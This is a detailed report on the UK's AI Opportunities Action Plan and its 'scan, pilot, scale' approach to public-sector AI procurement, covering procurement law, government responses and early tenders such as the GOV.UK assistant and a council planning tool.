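# The UK's AI Opportunities Action Plan and the "scan, pilot, scale" approach to public-sector AI procurement

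## How the plan came about and how the UK public sector buys technology

The AI Opportunities Action Plan is a report to the UK government in which the technology entrepreneur Matt Clifford made 50 recommendations on artificial intelligence (AI). The government published it on 13 January 2025, alongside a formal response. Most of the recommendations concern computing power, data, skills and regulation. Recommendations 31 to 46 deal mainly with the state's own use of AI. They are based on a method Clifford called "Scan > Pilot > Scale", which means finding where AI could help, testing it quickly at small cost, then rolling out what works across organisations.

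Clifford also wanted the state's purchases to help build a domestic AI industry. How realistic that is depends a good deal on who may bid for public contracts, how long a tender takes, and when a public body may skip one. The public sector spends more than £400 billion a year on goods and services, according to the Government Commercial Agency (2026), which now runs many of the state's shared purchasing agreements. AI is still a small but growing part of that spending. Piggott (2026), in *UK Public Sector AI Procurement Tracker*, counted AI contracts worth £582 million in 2024 and £1.18 billion in 2025. The total for roughly the first ten months of 2026 was already higher than for all of 2025.

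### Clifford and his commission

Clifford co-founded Entrepreneur First, which invests in people who want to start technology companies. In 2022 he became the first chair of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public body that funds ambitious research, and in 2023 he helped prepare the government's AI Safety Summit. Peter Kyle, the science secretary in the new Labour government, commissioned the plan from him on 26 July 2024. According to the press release, the UK government's *AI expert to lead Action Plan to ensure UK reaps the benefits*, his recommendations were due to reach Kyle in September. Under the terms of reference, the UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2024), he was to consider how to strengthen "public procurement processes and policy", among other things.

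On the day the plan was published, Clifford also became the prime minister's AI Opportunities Adviser, an unpaid role, according to the UK government's *Appointment of Matt Clifford CBE as the AI Opportunities Adviser* (2025). He left after about six months for personal reasons. His business interests have drawn some attention. By February 2025 he had disposed of his shares in the AI company Faculty Science, according to the UK government's *Matt Clifford's declared outside interests* (2024).

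In September 2026 the US AI company Anthropic announced that Matt Clifford was joining it. Chi Onwurah, the MP who chairs the Commons science committee, called this a "clear conflict of interest" with his post at ARIA, and he resigned as its chair (Jones, 2026, *Matt Clifford resigns as Aria chair over Anthropic role*). The science minister, McDonald (2026), told Onwurah that officials had learned of the move on 31 July and in August had agreed safeguards with the interim permanent secretary, their department's most senior civil servant. The move came about twenty months after the plan, so it is weak evidence about how Clifford drafted it, but it is relevant because the plan urges the state to buy more AI.

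### What Clifford proposed and what the government accepted

The UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025) has three goals. The first is to invest in the foundations of AI, meaning computing power, data, talent and regulation. The second is to spread the use of AI across the economy, with the public sector piloting and scaling products quickly and encouraging private firms to do the same. The third is to make the UK "an AI maker, not an AI taker", with British companies strong enough to have influence at important points in the industry. Thirty recommendations serve the first goal and nineteen the second. The only recommendation for the third is to create a new unit, UK Sovereign AI, to back such companies.

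One principle behind the recommendations is that government should "invest in becoming a great customer". Clifford argued that because the state buys so much, its choices can improve services, create markets for new products and give domestic firms early revenue. He added that this would take "radical change, especially in procurement".

The UK government responded to each recommendation in a table in *AI Opportunities Action Plan: government response* (2025). Forty-seven entries begin with "Agree", including all sixteen from 31 to 46. Two begin with "Partially agree": number 13, on a copyright-cleared collection of British media for training AI, and number 21, on using the immigration system to attract graduates of leading AI universities. Number 24, on copyright rules for text and data mining, has no verdict, only a note that the government had launched a consultation.

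Commentators have given other totals. Nugent (2025) wrote in *Matt Clifford steps down as UK prime minister's advisor on AI* that the government would take forward all 50 recommendations, and others have put the number accepted at 48. The figure of 50 does not fit the table, but it fits the foreword to the response, where the prime minister, Keir Starmer, endorsed the plan and promised to take its recommendations forward.

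Despite this agreement, none of the four actions listed in Kyle's written statement of the same day, the UK Parliament's *Publication of the AI Opportunities Action Plan and the Government Response* (2025), changes how a department buys software. The actions are zones for data centres, more public computing power, an energy council and a team to support British AI companies.

Kyle's department, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), was responsible for most of the delivery. DSIT no longer exists, because the government divided its functions among other departments in July 2026. According to the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes*, AI strategy and public-sector AI adoption moved to the Cabinet Office, while the Government Digital Service (GDS), which runs GOV.UK and other shared digital services, moved to an enlarged culture department. Anyone tracking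 a promise DSIT made in January 2025 now has to find out which department took it over.

### Three ways to buy software

A council that wants a tool to transcribe and summarise its social workers' meetings, for example, can run a full tender. It publishes a notice, invites bids, scores them against criteria announced in advance, and signs with the winner. This gives the widest choice, but the council has to write the specification, vet the bidders and defend its scoring if a losing bidder complains.

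The council can instead use a framework agreement, a contract with a list of approved suppliers. Someone else has already run the tender that produced the list and settled the main terms. The council places an order, known as a "call-off", often after a short contest among the listed firms. This is quicker, but firms that are not on the list cannot win.

The remaining route is a direct award, in which the council gives the contract to one supplier without competition. The law allows this only on specific grounds.

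Public bodies use frameworks more often for AI than for their purchases in general. Piggott, writing for Tussell, which sells data on government contracts, found 2,224 AI contracts between January 2018 and October 2026. Just over a third were call-offs from frameworks, compared with roughly a quarter of contracts in the wider public sector. The count relies on a keyword search of contract titles and descriptions, so it misses AI bought as part of a larger software deal. It also covers some very different purchases, including a £1 billion supercomputing contract at the Met Office.

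### The Crown Commercial Service and its AI agreements

The Crown Commercial Service (CCS), a Cabinet Office agency, set up frameworks and similar agreements for buying common goods and services such as laptops, electricity and cloud storage. Thousands of public bodies could use these agreements instead of each negotiating separately. Public bodies spent about £33 billion through them in the year to March 2025, according to IT Channel Oxygen's *'Greater value for the nation'* (2025). On 1 April 2026 CCS merged with several Cabinet Office commercial teams to form the Government Commercial Agency. Existing agreements and contracts stayed valid, according to the Government Commercial Agency's *Crown Commercial Service (CCS)*.

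CCS's agreement specifically for AI, RM6200, is a dynamic purchasing system, which resembles a framework except that new suppliers can join at any time. The notice on Find a Tender, the government's website for public contracts, gives a start date of 3 September 2020, an end date of 23 February 2026 and an estimated value of £400 million. CCS later extended the agreement to 23 February 2029.

The Government Commercial Agency's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* explains how a purchase works. The buyer logs in and sets filters for what it needs, from advice on where AI might help to software that reads medical scans. The system returns the suppliers that match every filter, which saves the buyer the work of finding and vetting them. The buyer has to use this list within two working days, because other suppliers may be joining and leaving out an eligible firm could break procurement rules. It still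 has to run a competition, in which it sends the suppliers a detailed specification, asks for bids, scores them and awards a contract of up to four years.

CCS planned at least one more AI agreement. Its notice for *AI and Automation* described a future "recommended vehicle" for all the AI and automation that central departments needed. The Government Commercial Agency's *Artificial intelligence solutions* lists nine agreements through which public bodies can buy AI, but none has that name. Apart from RM6200, most are general technology agreements, such as G-Cloud 14, an online catalogue of cloud services. One, SPARK, is for emerging technology.

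Buyers seem to get much of their AI through the general agreements. RM6200 is not in the top five of Piggott's ranking of frameworks by the value of AI orders. Those five are an agreement for servers and storage (£176 million), one for digital work in health (£160 million), two editions of G-Cloud, and one for data and analytics.

Central purchasing is still growing. In December 2026 the government launched a National Cloud Infrastructure Programme to combine £1 billion of cloud purchasing, and one of its stated aims is to give British firms better opportunities (Woollacott, 2026, *Government launches new cloud buying program*).

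### What small firms run into

A young AI company with the best product can still fail to qualify for a contract because of a common turnover test. If a buyer requires annual turnover of at least twice the contract's yearly value, a firm with £300,000 in annual sales cannot bid for work worth £400,000 a year. Buyers use the test because a supplier that goes bankrupt halfway through a contract leaves a service without support. But the test measures the company's age and size, not the quality of its software.

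Track record requirements have a similar effect. Buyers often want examples of comparable contracts, preferably with other public bodies. A firm selling a new kind of tool has none, and it cannot get any until a buyer waives the requirement.

Bidding also takes staff time. RM6200, which CCS designed to be easy to join, comes with twelve "joint schedules" and 23 "order schedules" of contract terms. They cover insurance, guarantees, financial difficulties, staff transfers and much else, though some apply only to particular buyers, such as the Ministry of Defence. A large contractor has a bid team to read the terms, but in a company of six people, whoever reads them is probably also building the product.

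A company that starts up after a closed framework has chosen its suppliers may wait years for the next round, or work as a subcontractor to a firm that got in. Piggott advises suppliers to subcontract if they cannot secure a place. To reduce these barriers, Clifford proposes compensating startups for the tender rounds they get through and relying less on frameworks for national tenders.

### The Procurement Act 2023

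The main procurement rules changed six weeks after the plan came out, when the Procurement Act 2023 took effect on 24 February 2025. *The Procurement Act 2023*, by the law firm Ashurst, had given that date in advance. The Act covers England, Wales and Northern Ireland, while Scotland has its own rules. Section 12 requires buyers to consider whether they can remove or reduce barriers to smaller firms. Section 22 stops them from demanding audited accounts from companies that do not have to produce them, or demanding insurance before the contract is awarded. Turnover and experience tests remain lawful if they are proportionate.

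**Competitive flexible procedure.** The old regulations offered several kinds of multi-stage tender, each with its own steps. The UK government's *Module 3 procurement procedures* names five, including competitive dialogue and innovation partnerships. The *Procurement Act 2023* replaced these with a single competitive flexible procedure and kept the open tender, in which anyone may submit a full bid in one stage. Section 20 defines the new procedure loosely, as "such other competitive tendering procedure as the contracting authority considers appropriate". Under either procedure, the buyer starts by publishing a tender notice, according to the UK government's *Guidance: Competitive Tendering Procedures*.

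The Digital Planning Directory's *What is a Competitive Tendering Procedure?* gives the examples of shortlisting firms first and holding demonstrations before final bids. The council with the transcription problem could ask for two-page proposals, give the best five firms a set of practice recordings, pay two of them for a month's trial and then choose. Clifford recommended this sort of staged tender for AI. This required no new law, because buyers were about to gain the power to run such tenders, but it was unclear whether they would use it.

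The Act's full tendering rules apply only to contracts above certain values. Since 1 January 2026, the threshold for goods and services has been £135,018 for central government and NHS trusts, down from £139,688 (LUPC, *New financial thresholds from 1 January 2026*). For councils, universities and other local bodies, it is £207,720. The thresholds include VAT, and the government revises them every two years to allow for currency movements and meet its trade obligations (Osborne Clarke, *Regulatory Outlook*, 2026).

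Small changes in the thresholds can matter for a pilot. In December 2025 a department could have bought a tool costing £138,000 including VAT (£115,000 before VAT) without a full tender under the Act, but it could not a month later, though a council still can. Below the thresholds, the Act also limits what buyers can ask about a supplier's suitability, as the law firm Bevan Brittan notes, which makes small contracts the easiest place for a new firm to start.

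**Direct award.** Schedule 5 to the Act lists the grounds on which a buyer may skip competition. Four of them are the likeliest to come up with AI:

- Only one supplier can do the work, for instance because it owns the rights to software that a hospital must connect to.
- The need is extremely urgent and the buyer could not have avoided it, as when a cyberattack disables a benefits system.
- The buyer needs more from an existing supplier, and a different product would be incompatible with what it already has.
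- The contract is for a prototype or another novel product that the buyer wants to test or develop. A police force could use this ground to try out a new tool for sorting video evidence.

The prototype ground suits pilots well, but it does not cover later routine purchases of the same product. The ground for additional supplies carries more risk for competition, because a supplier that wins a small first contract may become so hard to replace that it gets later contracts without having to compete for them.

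Schedule 2 exempts certain contracts for research and development services from the Act, provided that the work is meant to benefit the public. Suppose a department wants to know whether a model can read handwritten nineteenth-century land records. It could pay a small company to investigate and build a prototype without following the Act's tendering procedures. If the prototype worked and the department wanted a finished system for every archive in the country, the Act would apply in full to that purchase. The company that did the research would have to compete for the larger contract, unless the department could show a ground for direct award.

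## What scan, pilot, scale asks government to do

Clifford complained that the public sector already used AI well in places, but often "at small scale and in silos". To fix this, he proposed the scan, pilot, scale approach, which DSIT would help other public bodies follow. The department could draw on GDS and on the Incubator for Artificial Intelligence (i.AI), a government team that builds and tests AI tools for public services.

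In its response, the UK government took the recommendations one at a time:

| No. | What Clifford recommended | What DSIT promised | Date given |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 | An AI lead for each government mission | Appoint them | Update in autumn 2025, then ongoing |
| 32 | A team to track AI products and their uses | Build it | Update in autumn 2025 |
| 33 | Two-way partnerships with AI vendors and startups | "Explore" them | Update in summer 2025 |
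| 34 | A guide to building, buying or running challenges | Develop it | Summer 2025 |
| 35 | A team that builds prototypes quickly | Have one in the new digital centre | Launch of the centre |
| 36 | Help with hiring AI specialists | Build on work by i.AI and GDS | Ongoing, update in autumn 2025 |
| 37 | An environment for experiments | Build on i.AI's | Update in autumn 2025 |
| 38 | Faster procurement in stages | "Scope and understand options" | Update in autumn 2025 |
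| 39 | A scaling service with central funding | "Scope the development" of one | Update in autumn 2025 |
| 40 | National AI tenders | "Scope options" | Update in autumn 2025 |
| 41 | A shared AI technology stack | Learn from other countries and "explore options" | Update in autumn 2025 |
| 42 | Compulsory interoperability and reusable code | Commit to both "whenever appropriate" | Update in autumn 2025 |
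| 43 | Smarter buying from AI firms | "Procure smartly" | Update in autumn 2025 |
| 44 | Government systems that outside firms can connect to | "Scope options" | Update in autumn 2025 |
| 45 | A public AI Knowledge Hub | Pilot it | Summer 2025 |
| 46 | A set of quick wins within three months | Work on five | Summer 2025 |

DSIT agreed to everything in the table, but six of its replies (33, 38, 39, 40, 41 and 44) only promise to scope or explore something, which it could have done by writing an internal options paper. Those six cover the three proposals that would do most to change how public bodies buy AI: staged procurement, the scaling service and national tenders. Another six replies (31, 32, 34, 35, 45 and 46) are firm enough for an outsider to check. The remaining four are vaguer, and the reply to 43 more or less repeats the recommendation. Only four of the sixteen entries have a delivery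 date, while the rest have a date for an update.

The response also reprinted most recommendations in shortened form. It left out Clifford's pay benchmark for specialists, his proposal to pay startups between rounds of a tender and his advice to avoid frameworks. Elsewhere, the government said it intended to accept the recommendations on adoption "in full", so it may have meant to include these details, but it did not specifically commit to any of them.

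### Scanning for uses

The missions were five broad goals that the Labour government had set itself, such as faster economic growth. Clifford wanted each mission's AI lead to start from what users need and to work with a central team that knows the technology. For example, the health lead might find that hospital doctors spend hours on discharge letters, and the central team would know which products can draft them and how well.

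The partnerships with vendors would let officials learn what companies plan to release and tell them about public-sector problems while products are still being developed. The law firm Burges Salmon, in *AI Opportunities Action Plan: Impacts on Public Procurement* (2025), argued that without these early conversations, public bodies would find it hard to define what they want to buy. A company that helps shape a tender could then win it unfairly, so buyers have to give its competitors the same information.

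DSIT has done at least part of this. By January 2026 i.AI had a scanning function that gave companies a "single front door" to government, according to the UK government's progress report.

### Building and testing

Recommendation 34 calls for a "framework" for sourcing AI, which here means a decision guide, not a list of approved suppliers. A department might build a tool itself if its needs are unusual, buy one if good products exist, or run an innovation challenge, in which several firms try to solve a problem nobody has solved yet. Clifford wanted the guide to change as evaluations came in.

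DSIT promised the guide for summer 2025. The closest equivalent seems to be the Digital Sourcing Strategy, on when to build and when to buy, which was due in March 2026. Ian Murray, the minister for digital government, paused it that spring. Global Government Forum's *UK closes AI pilots amid ‘strategic changes’ to prioritise legacy tech overhaul* (2026) reported that he wanted officials to renegotiate large technology contracts instead of writing new guidance. The strategy was still under review in July, according to Trendall's *Six months on, how is the digital roadmap progressing?* (2026). The government had meanwhile adopted an AI Commercial Strategy that favours buying from the market and running challenges, which gave departments a general preference to follow, though not a guide.

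The prototyping team and the experimentation environment would provide engineers, designers, data, language models and computing power, so that each pilot does not have to arrange its own. The pilots depend heavily on whether government can hire the engineers. Clifford proposed paying AI specialists at least 75% of the private-sector rate, a figure he took from the Tony Blair Institute, and creating a technical career path within the senior civil service.

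Albert Sanchez-Graells, a specialist in procurement law, doubted that the public sector had the staff to carry out "scan, pilot, scale". In *The UK's AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025), an assessment published the day the plan came out, he agreed with several proposals, including more use of open-source software, but argued that the shortage of digital skills would limit how well public bodies could write AI contracts and check suppliers' performance.

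Plenty of evidence supports his view. In 2024 the civil service failed to fill about half of the digital and data jobs it advertised, and seven in ten departments had trouble hiring and keeping people with AI skills, according to Futurescot's *Poor quality data and legacy IT systems present significant challenges*. The shortage extends to buyers. MPs found that only 15 of the 6,000 people in the government's commercial network managed technology suppliers full time, according to Markson's *Government 'lacks capability' to address longstanding digital procurement issues* (2025). Departments spend around £14 billion a year with those suppliers.

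Clifford did identify the skills gap, and a central team that many bodies can borrow is a sensible way to use scarce people. But DSIT could not make departments hire anyone. Emran Mian, its permanent secretary, told the Commons Public Accounts Committee in a letter of 11 May 2026 that GDS does not control departments' hiring or pay, and that departments may be unable to recruit permanent digital staff even when they have the money (summarised in Beyond the Vote's *Letter from the Permanent Secretary*, 2026). Two months later, Mian (2026) said that digital staff made up about 5% of the civil service, against a target of 10% by 2030, and admitted that the government had no clear forecasts of its demand for AI skills.

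### Paying for a tender in stages

Under Recommendation 38, Clifford's most specific proposal on procurement, public bodies could quickly get small sums for pilots and would add checks only as spending grew. He encouraged them to use the competitive flexible procedure, which lets the buyer design the stages, and to pay startups for the rounds they get through.

Suppose that a group of councils wants a tool to transcribe and summarise social workers' meetings. With invented figures, a gated tender could go like this:

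1. Ten firms receive £20,000 each to run their software on the same practice recordings, which contain no real personal data. This costs £200,000, and the councils need only a short contract and basic checks.
2. The best three firms receive £150,000 each for a three-month trial with social workers. This costs £450,000. The councils now check security and data protection, and count how often a summary leaves out something important.
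3. One firm wins a £2 million contract, after full financial checks and with guarantees about the quality of the service.

The councils spend £650,000 before they make the large commitment, and they can stop there if all three trials go badly. If they continue, they will spend £2.65 million in total. The seven firms eliminated in the first round receive £20,000 each, and the two eliminated after the trials receive a total of £170,000 each.

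The councils could instead read ten written bids and award the £2 million to the best. This would save £650,000 if they chose well. But the quality of a bid depends partly on how good the company is at writing bids, and the councils would not see the software in daily use until after they had signed.

Whether the trials are worth the money depends on how often contracts awarded on paper bids would fail. The trials cost £650,000, or 32.5% of the £2 million main contract, so to pay for themselves in avoided waste alone, they have to reduce the chance of wasting the £2 million by at least 32.5 percentage points. If half of such contracts would fail after a paper contest and one in ten after trials, the expected loss falls from £1 million to £850,000 (£650,000 for the trials plus a tenth of £2 million). If only three in ten would fail after a paper contest, the expected loss without trials is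 £600,000, which is less than the cost of the trials alone.

This sum leaves out the harm a bad tool does once thousands of people rely on it, which strengthens the case for trials. It also leaves out the months that trials take, and counting those would weaken the case. The sum suggests that gates suit big purchases best, because the same £650,000 would be only 1.3% of a £50 million national rollout.

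Others have supported the general idea. The Open Contracting Partnership's *AI readiness in the public sector* recommends quick access to low-risk AI for experiments and a structured way to scale what works. Adam Leon Smith, a fellow of the computing institute BCS, approved of cheap "fail-fast" tests, as long as strong technical standards prevent a rushed rollout.

The UK government's *Competitive tendering procedures* lists a stage in which suppliers deliver a pilot as one option for complex contracts. Burges Salmon also thought that a pilot contract could lead to a longer one if the buyer planned carefully. In the example, the councils would have to advertise the £2 million contract at the outset. If they advertised only a pilot, they could not simply award the larger contract to the supplier that won it.

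Sanchez-Graells worried about the competitive flexible procedure, which he called "DIY", because every buyer designs its own version. A company bidding to five public bodies might have to learn five sets of rules, which would raise its costs and give losing bidders more grounds to sue. Buyers had rarely used the older multi-stage procedures, so he thought it "excessively optimistic" to expect them to design good new ones. He proposed a single version of the procedure for all buyers to use when procuring AI.

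The payments Clifford proposed would cover some of the bidders' costs, but not the cost of entering the first round. Buyers could all use the same order of rounds, contract terms and payment rules while varying the tests, since a tool that reads chest scans needs different tests from a chatbot. This standard procedure would keep most of what Clifford wanted, and a six-person company would have to learn it only once.

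DSIT was still working on this well over a year later. In another letter to the committee, dated 18 May 2026, Mian said the government was testing the new Act's flexibilities through a Commercial Innovation Hub. According to Beyond the Vote's *Letter from the Permanent Secretary* (2026), he also moved the deadline for its work on AI procurement from January to September 2026.

Gated tenders need staged budgets, because a department cannot promise a third round if its money runs out after the second. In September 2025 the government began to pilot "staggered funding for innovative technologies", as Trendall reported. This applies the logic of recommendation 38 to budgets, and is probably the closest the government has come to adopting that recommendation.

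### From a pilot to a national service

The trade body techUK welcomed scan, pilot, scale because, it said in Government Technology's *From plan to action*, promising technology projects are too often "stranded at the pilot stage". A successful pilot in one department does not give other departments the money or staff to copy it. Clifford's scaling service would choose a few proven pilots and give them senior backing, central funding and shared tools, aiming to take some of them nationwide.

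Experience since then supports the diagnosis. GDS's *What we learned from the Prime Minister's AI Exemplars programme* (2026) reviewed pilots across government and found that departments could run them well, but that scaling was slow and took a lot of resources. Teams repeatedly met the same problems, including procurement constraints, data that was not ready and difficulty proving value early. Several departments were also doing similar work in parallel. GDS concluded that the centre should back fewer, larger projects, which is close to what Clifford had recommended and DSIT had only agreed to scope.

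Under recommendation 40, government would run national AI tenders so that each hospital or police force doesn't have to run its own. Clifford's example was the NHS AI Diagnostic Fund, which allocated £21 million to twelve imaging networks covering 66 hospital trusts, or about £318,000 per trust. The example is an imperfect fit because the fund divided its money among the networks instead of making one national purchase.

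He added that these tenders should encourage new entrants and avoid commercial frameworks where possible. Sanchez-Graells found this odd because a product that is ready to scale should be fairly standard, and buying it in volume through a shared agreement should lower the price. Burges Salmon saw the advice as a way to lower barriers for less established firms.

Both arguments have some merit, but Clifford's applies mainly to frameworks that close their list of suppliers for years. RM6200, the state's dynamic purchasing system for AI, stays open to new firms. It had 598 suppliers by May 2026, around 85% of them small or medium-sized, according to Mian's letter of 18 May. Listed suppliers don't necessarily win orders, though. Sanchez-Graells himself suspected that frameworks, even ones that reopen periodically, are a poor choice in a fast-moving market. He asked whether dynamic markets, the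 new Act's equivalent of dynamic purchasing systems, would work better. Dynamic markets would admit new suppliers and still let public bodies buy together.

A national tender can also leave the whole country dependent on one supplier. Recommendations 41 and 42 would reduce that risk. The shared technology stack would be a set of models, software and infrastructure able to handle tens or hundreds of millions of interactions with citizens. Developers would build tools from reusable parts, on standard infrastructure and with open code where possible, so that another company could take over or replace one part without rebuilding the rest. Clifford wanted to make interoperability and reuse mandatory. DSIT's wording, "whenever appropriate", lets each department decide, and a department that is in a hurry and has a supplier that prefers to keep its code private can easily decide against them.

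### Contracts, shared lessons and quick wins

AI products change quickly, and a four-year contract can tie a public body to an old one. Under recommendation 43, contracts would include "contemplation" clauses, which oblige the contractor to review newer technologies regularly and adopt them. Sanchez-Graells was unsure whether the term meant this or a right for the buyer to change or end the contract when technology changes. Clifford's wording favours the first meaning, which is also how Burges Salmon reads it. Such a clause needs more detail than Clifford gave. If the supplier of the transcription tool switches to a new language model, someone has to pay for the change and retest the summaries, because a model that is better on average may still make new kinds of mistakes.

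In recommendation 44, Clifford proposed that government systems have application programming interfaces (APIs), which would let outside developers' software exchange data with them. An architect's design software could then submit a planning application directly. DSIT replied that it would scope options, including staged procurement and national tenders, but these are its answers to recommendations 38 and 40 and have little to do with APIs.

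The AI Knowledge Hub would collect guidance, results, case studies and open-source tools in one place. In March 2025 the Public Accounts Committee found that government had no systematic way of bringing together what it learned from pilots, including failed ones (Sanchez-Graells, *New UK report on Use of AI in Government contains exportable lessons*). DSIT has since used the hub to share findings from pilots it closed, and decided to put its guidance on responsible AI procurement there instead of publishing it separately. Clifford wanted the hub to be open to private firms as well, but the UK government's *Prime Minister's AI Exemplars* describes it as "intra-government". A startup that cannot see the results of earlier pilots lacks much of the information that would help it design a better bid.

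Clifford gave the government three months to find some quick wins, and DSIT named five on the day the plan came out:

- Scale and open-source one or two AI tools that public bodies were already piloting.
- Scale an AI tool that helps citizens deal with government. techUK's *The UK's AI moment* took this to mean tools such as the GOV.UK chatbot.
- Run hackathons on the five missions, partly to involve startups.
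- Pilot the AI Knowledge Hub.
- Appoint the AI leads for the missions.

The last two were already recommendations 45 and 31, and none of the five changes how government buys AI. The response also singled out Caddy, an assistant for Citizens Advice staff, as a pilot to scale up, but DSIT had closed it by May 2026.

### Money and local government

Sanchez-Graells thought that without a dedicated investment plan, "these recommendations cannot be implemented". Neither Clifford nor the government had said how much public money would be available. The Open Data Institute (ODI), which campaigns for better use of data, supported much of the plan but made the same criticism. Like techUK, it looked to the coming Spending Review, which sets departments' budgets for several years, for the details.

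The June 2025 spending review set aside £2 billion to implement the plan, including £240 million for the AI Security Institute, according to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*. Pinsent Masons reported that up to £500 million was for Sovereign AI, which leaves roughly £1.26 billion for everything else, including a twentyfold expansion of public computing power for AI research. The money covers the four years from 2026-27. Highways Magazine noted plans for a public-sector AI Adoption Fund, the item closest to Clifford's centrally funded scaling service. GDS received a separate increase of £117.2 million, according to Think Digital Partners' *DSIT spending plans put digital government and AI at heart of reform* (2026). The objection that there was no money is therefore out of date, but it is still hard to tell how much of the funding is for pilots and staged tenders.

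He also complained that the plan is mostly about central government. Missions, their delivery boards and DSIT's specialist teams all belong to Whitehall. A district council with one or two procurement officers has none of these, and he expected such councils to struggle to apply the plan to their own purchasing. He pointed to the Ada Lovelace Institute's proposal for a national taskforce on AI procurement in local government.

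Clifford had local services in mind to some extent, since national tenders and reusable code would let a council adopt a tool without choosing or building it alone. The government also promised to work with local authorities to find uses for AI. It has since set up a unit called GDS Local and developed tools for councils, including Minute, which summarises meetings, and Extract, which turns old planning documents into data. These measures help with problems Whitehall has already chosen to work on, but a council that wants to buy something different still has to design its own tender under the new Act.

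## The first tenders, pilots and rollouts, 2025 to 2026

DSIT planned an AI assistant for GOV.UK, the government's main website, around the "scan, pilot, scale" approach from the outset. The assistant would be an agent, meaning software that can carry out tasks as well as answer questions. Someone looking for work could describe their situation once, and the assistant would suggest training, explain what support they could get and send them to the right service.

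### The GOV.UK assistant

DSIT's *National AI Tender for frontier AI companies* (2025), a notice to possible suppliers dated 25 March, divided the work as follows:

- **Scan.** DSIT had already talked to AI companies about what their agents could do, while the GOV.UK app team studied what users needed.
- **Pilot, 2025/26.** DSIT would test agents that help people aged 16 to 34 with education, apprenticeships and careers.
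- **Scale, 2026/27.** All users would get the service, provided that it had passed a series of "go/no-go gates" on its value and feasibility.

DSIT called this one of the first national AI tenders and one of the first uses of the competitive flexible procedure. It wanted companies with their own large language models. Consultancies and firms that install other companies' AI could join the pilot tender only as partners of another bidder. DSIT marked the contract as particularly suitable for small and medium-sized firms, although very few of them train large language models.

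The tender that followed on 18 August was an open competition below the legal threshold, with an estimated value of £0, according to DSIT's *GOV.UK Agentic AI Companion* (2025). The contract would run from October 2025 to October 2026, with a possible extension to April 2027. techUK's *GOV.UK Agentic AI Companion Procurement* (2025) explains that the value was zero because the winner would work on the pilot for 12 months without pay. This put the contract below every threshold, so the Act's full tendering rules did not apply. DSIT therefore ran its first national AI tender without using the competitive flexible procedure, which Clifford had recommended for such purchases.

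In January 2026 the government announced that it had chosen Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Anthropic had signed a memorandum of understanding with the government in February 2025, a month before DSIT's first notice. Clifford, who joined the company in 2026, had left his post as the prime minister's adviser before the tender opened. The assistant will serve jobseekers first. It will remember earlier conversations, though users can opt out and control what it remembers.

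An unpaid pilot is expensive for the company that runs it. A hypothetical team of eight people, each costing £100,000 a year, would cost the supplier £800,000 a year before any computing power. A large AI company can treat this as the price of getting into government, but a startup with annual sales of £300,000 cannot afford it. techUK acknowledged that the lack of pay was "limiting participation". It told smaller firms to expect paid contracts later for supporting work such as security, data engineering and testing, but DSIT had not confirmed any. Clifford wanted the state to pay startups while they competed, whereas under this arrangement they could at best hope for paid work on a larger company's product.

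DSIT had reasons to do it this way. Few companies could supply a good enough model, and if the pilot fails, the public loses only staff time. A successful pilot would create a bigger difficulty, because a paid national service would almost certainly exceed the threshold and the government would need a new competition or a legal ground for a direct award. Anthropic would enter any such competition after a year inside GDS's systems. The company intends to have its engineers work beside GDS staff so that the government can maintain the assistant without Anthropic's help, but GDS would still have to retest the assistant if it switched to another company's model.

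Futurescot's *Anthropic to build and pilot a dedicated AI assistant tool* reported in January that the pilot would probably begin later in 2026. The government does not appear to have announced that it has started, and the contract's original end date has passed. There is no sign of the scale stage planned for 2026/27, which depends on the pilot's results.

GDS has taken GOV.UK Chat from testing to release, though it is much simpler than the agent DSIT described in 2025. It answers questions from the website's 80,000 pages of guidance but does not try to give advice. GDS's *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (2026) credits scan, pilot, scale for the way the team developed it. GDS put the chatbot in the GOV.UK app without publicity on 26 March 2026 and launched it officially on 14 May. In those seven weeks, more than 7,800 people asked over 15,000 questions.

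The government is also developing other AI tools for jobseekers. From January 2027, i.AI engineers will work inside the Liverpool City Region's combined authority and its six councils, according to the Cabinet Office's *Government’s top AI engineers to help Liverpool’s young people into work* (2026). They will build publicly owned tools that guide 16 to 24-year-olds towards jobs and training. DSIT had originally aimed the GOV.UK pilot at much the same people.

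### The contest for a planning tool

A tender for planning software came closer to Clifford's idea of buying in stages. The Ministry of Housing, Communities and Local Government (MHCLG) wanted a tool to help council officers decide householder applications, such as those for extensions and loft conversions. The National Audit Office (NAO) had reported in *Government's approach to technology suppliers* (2025) that the government's central digital experts had no formal responsibility for digital procurement. Having DSIT's Commercial Innovation Hub run the tender dealt with that weakness.

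The procurement record from the Cabinet Office (2026) shows how the tender worked:

1. DSIT published the notice on 27 October 2025, with an estimated value of £10 million including VAT. Bidders had until 21 November to answer questions about their finances, security and technical ability.
2. Up to five bidders went through to the next stage. Each had two weeks to build a working prototype, unpaid, and then demonstrated it live for an hour. The demonstration counted for 40% of the score, written answers for 40% and price for 20%.
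3. The winner would run a pilot of about three months. MHCLG alone would then decide whether to pay for a further 12 months of development and rollout, and later for support.

Google Cloud won the contract on 5 February 2026, with Google DeepMind and the British company Faculty as partners. It is worth £6.9 million before VAT, according to DSIT's *MHCLG Augmented Planning Decisions* (2026). The losing bidders were AtkinsRéalis, Cognizant, Endava and PA Consulting. None of the five bidders was a small or medium-sized firm.

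DSIT had tried to include smaller firms. techUK's *Procurement opportunity* (2025) told leading AI companies that they would score better if they teamed up with smaller British ones. Google's British partner was Faculty, in which Clifford had once held shares. Faculty now belongs to the consultancy Accenture, according to Computer Weekly's *Google Cloud Summit*. Two weeks of unpaid work cost far less than a year of it, but a six-person company would have to stop most of its other work to build the prototype. Paying the five finalists £20,000 each, as in the earlier example of a staged tender, would have added £100,000, or about 1.4% of the contract's value.

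The process was fairly quick until the award, which took 101 days. Signing the contract took another 75, and work began on 5 May 2026, three and a half months later than planned. The government had said in January that its new "AI Accelerator Tenders" would let suppliers build regional-scale products in six months. The planning tender seems to be one of these, since DSIT called its prototype stage the "Accelerator" phase, but work on it began slightly more than six months after the notice.

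The government aimed to hold regional trials by May 2026. According to i.AI's page *Building better planning*, trials began in Camden, Barnet and Dorset in early May, which meets the deadline if three councils count as a region. But *AI planning tool had 'personality' bent on rejecting applications* (Osley, 2026) reports that Camden said in an October freedom of information reply that its officers had not used the tool on any live application. The council had instead supplied about 100 recently decided cases to help develop it.

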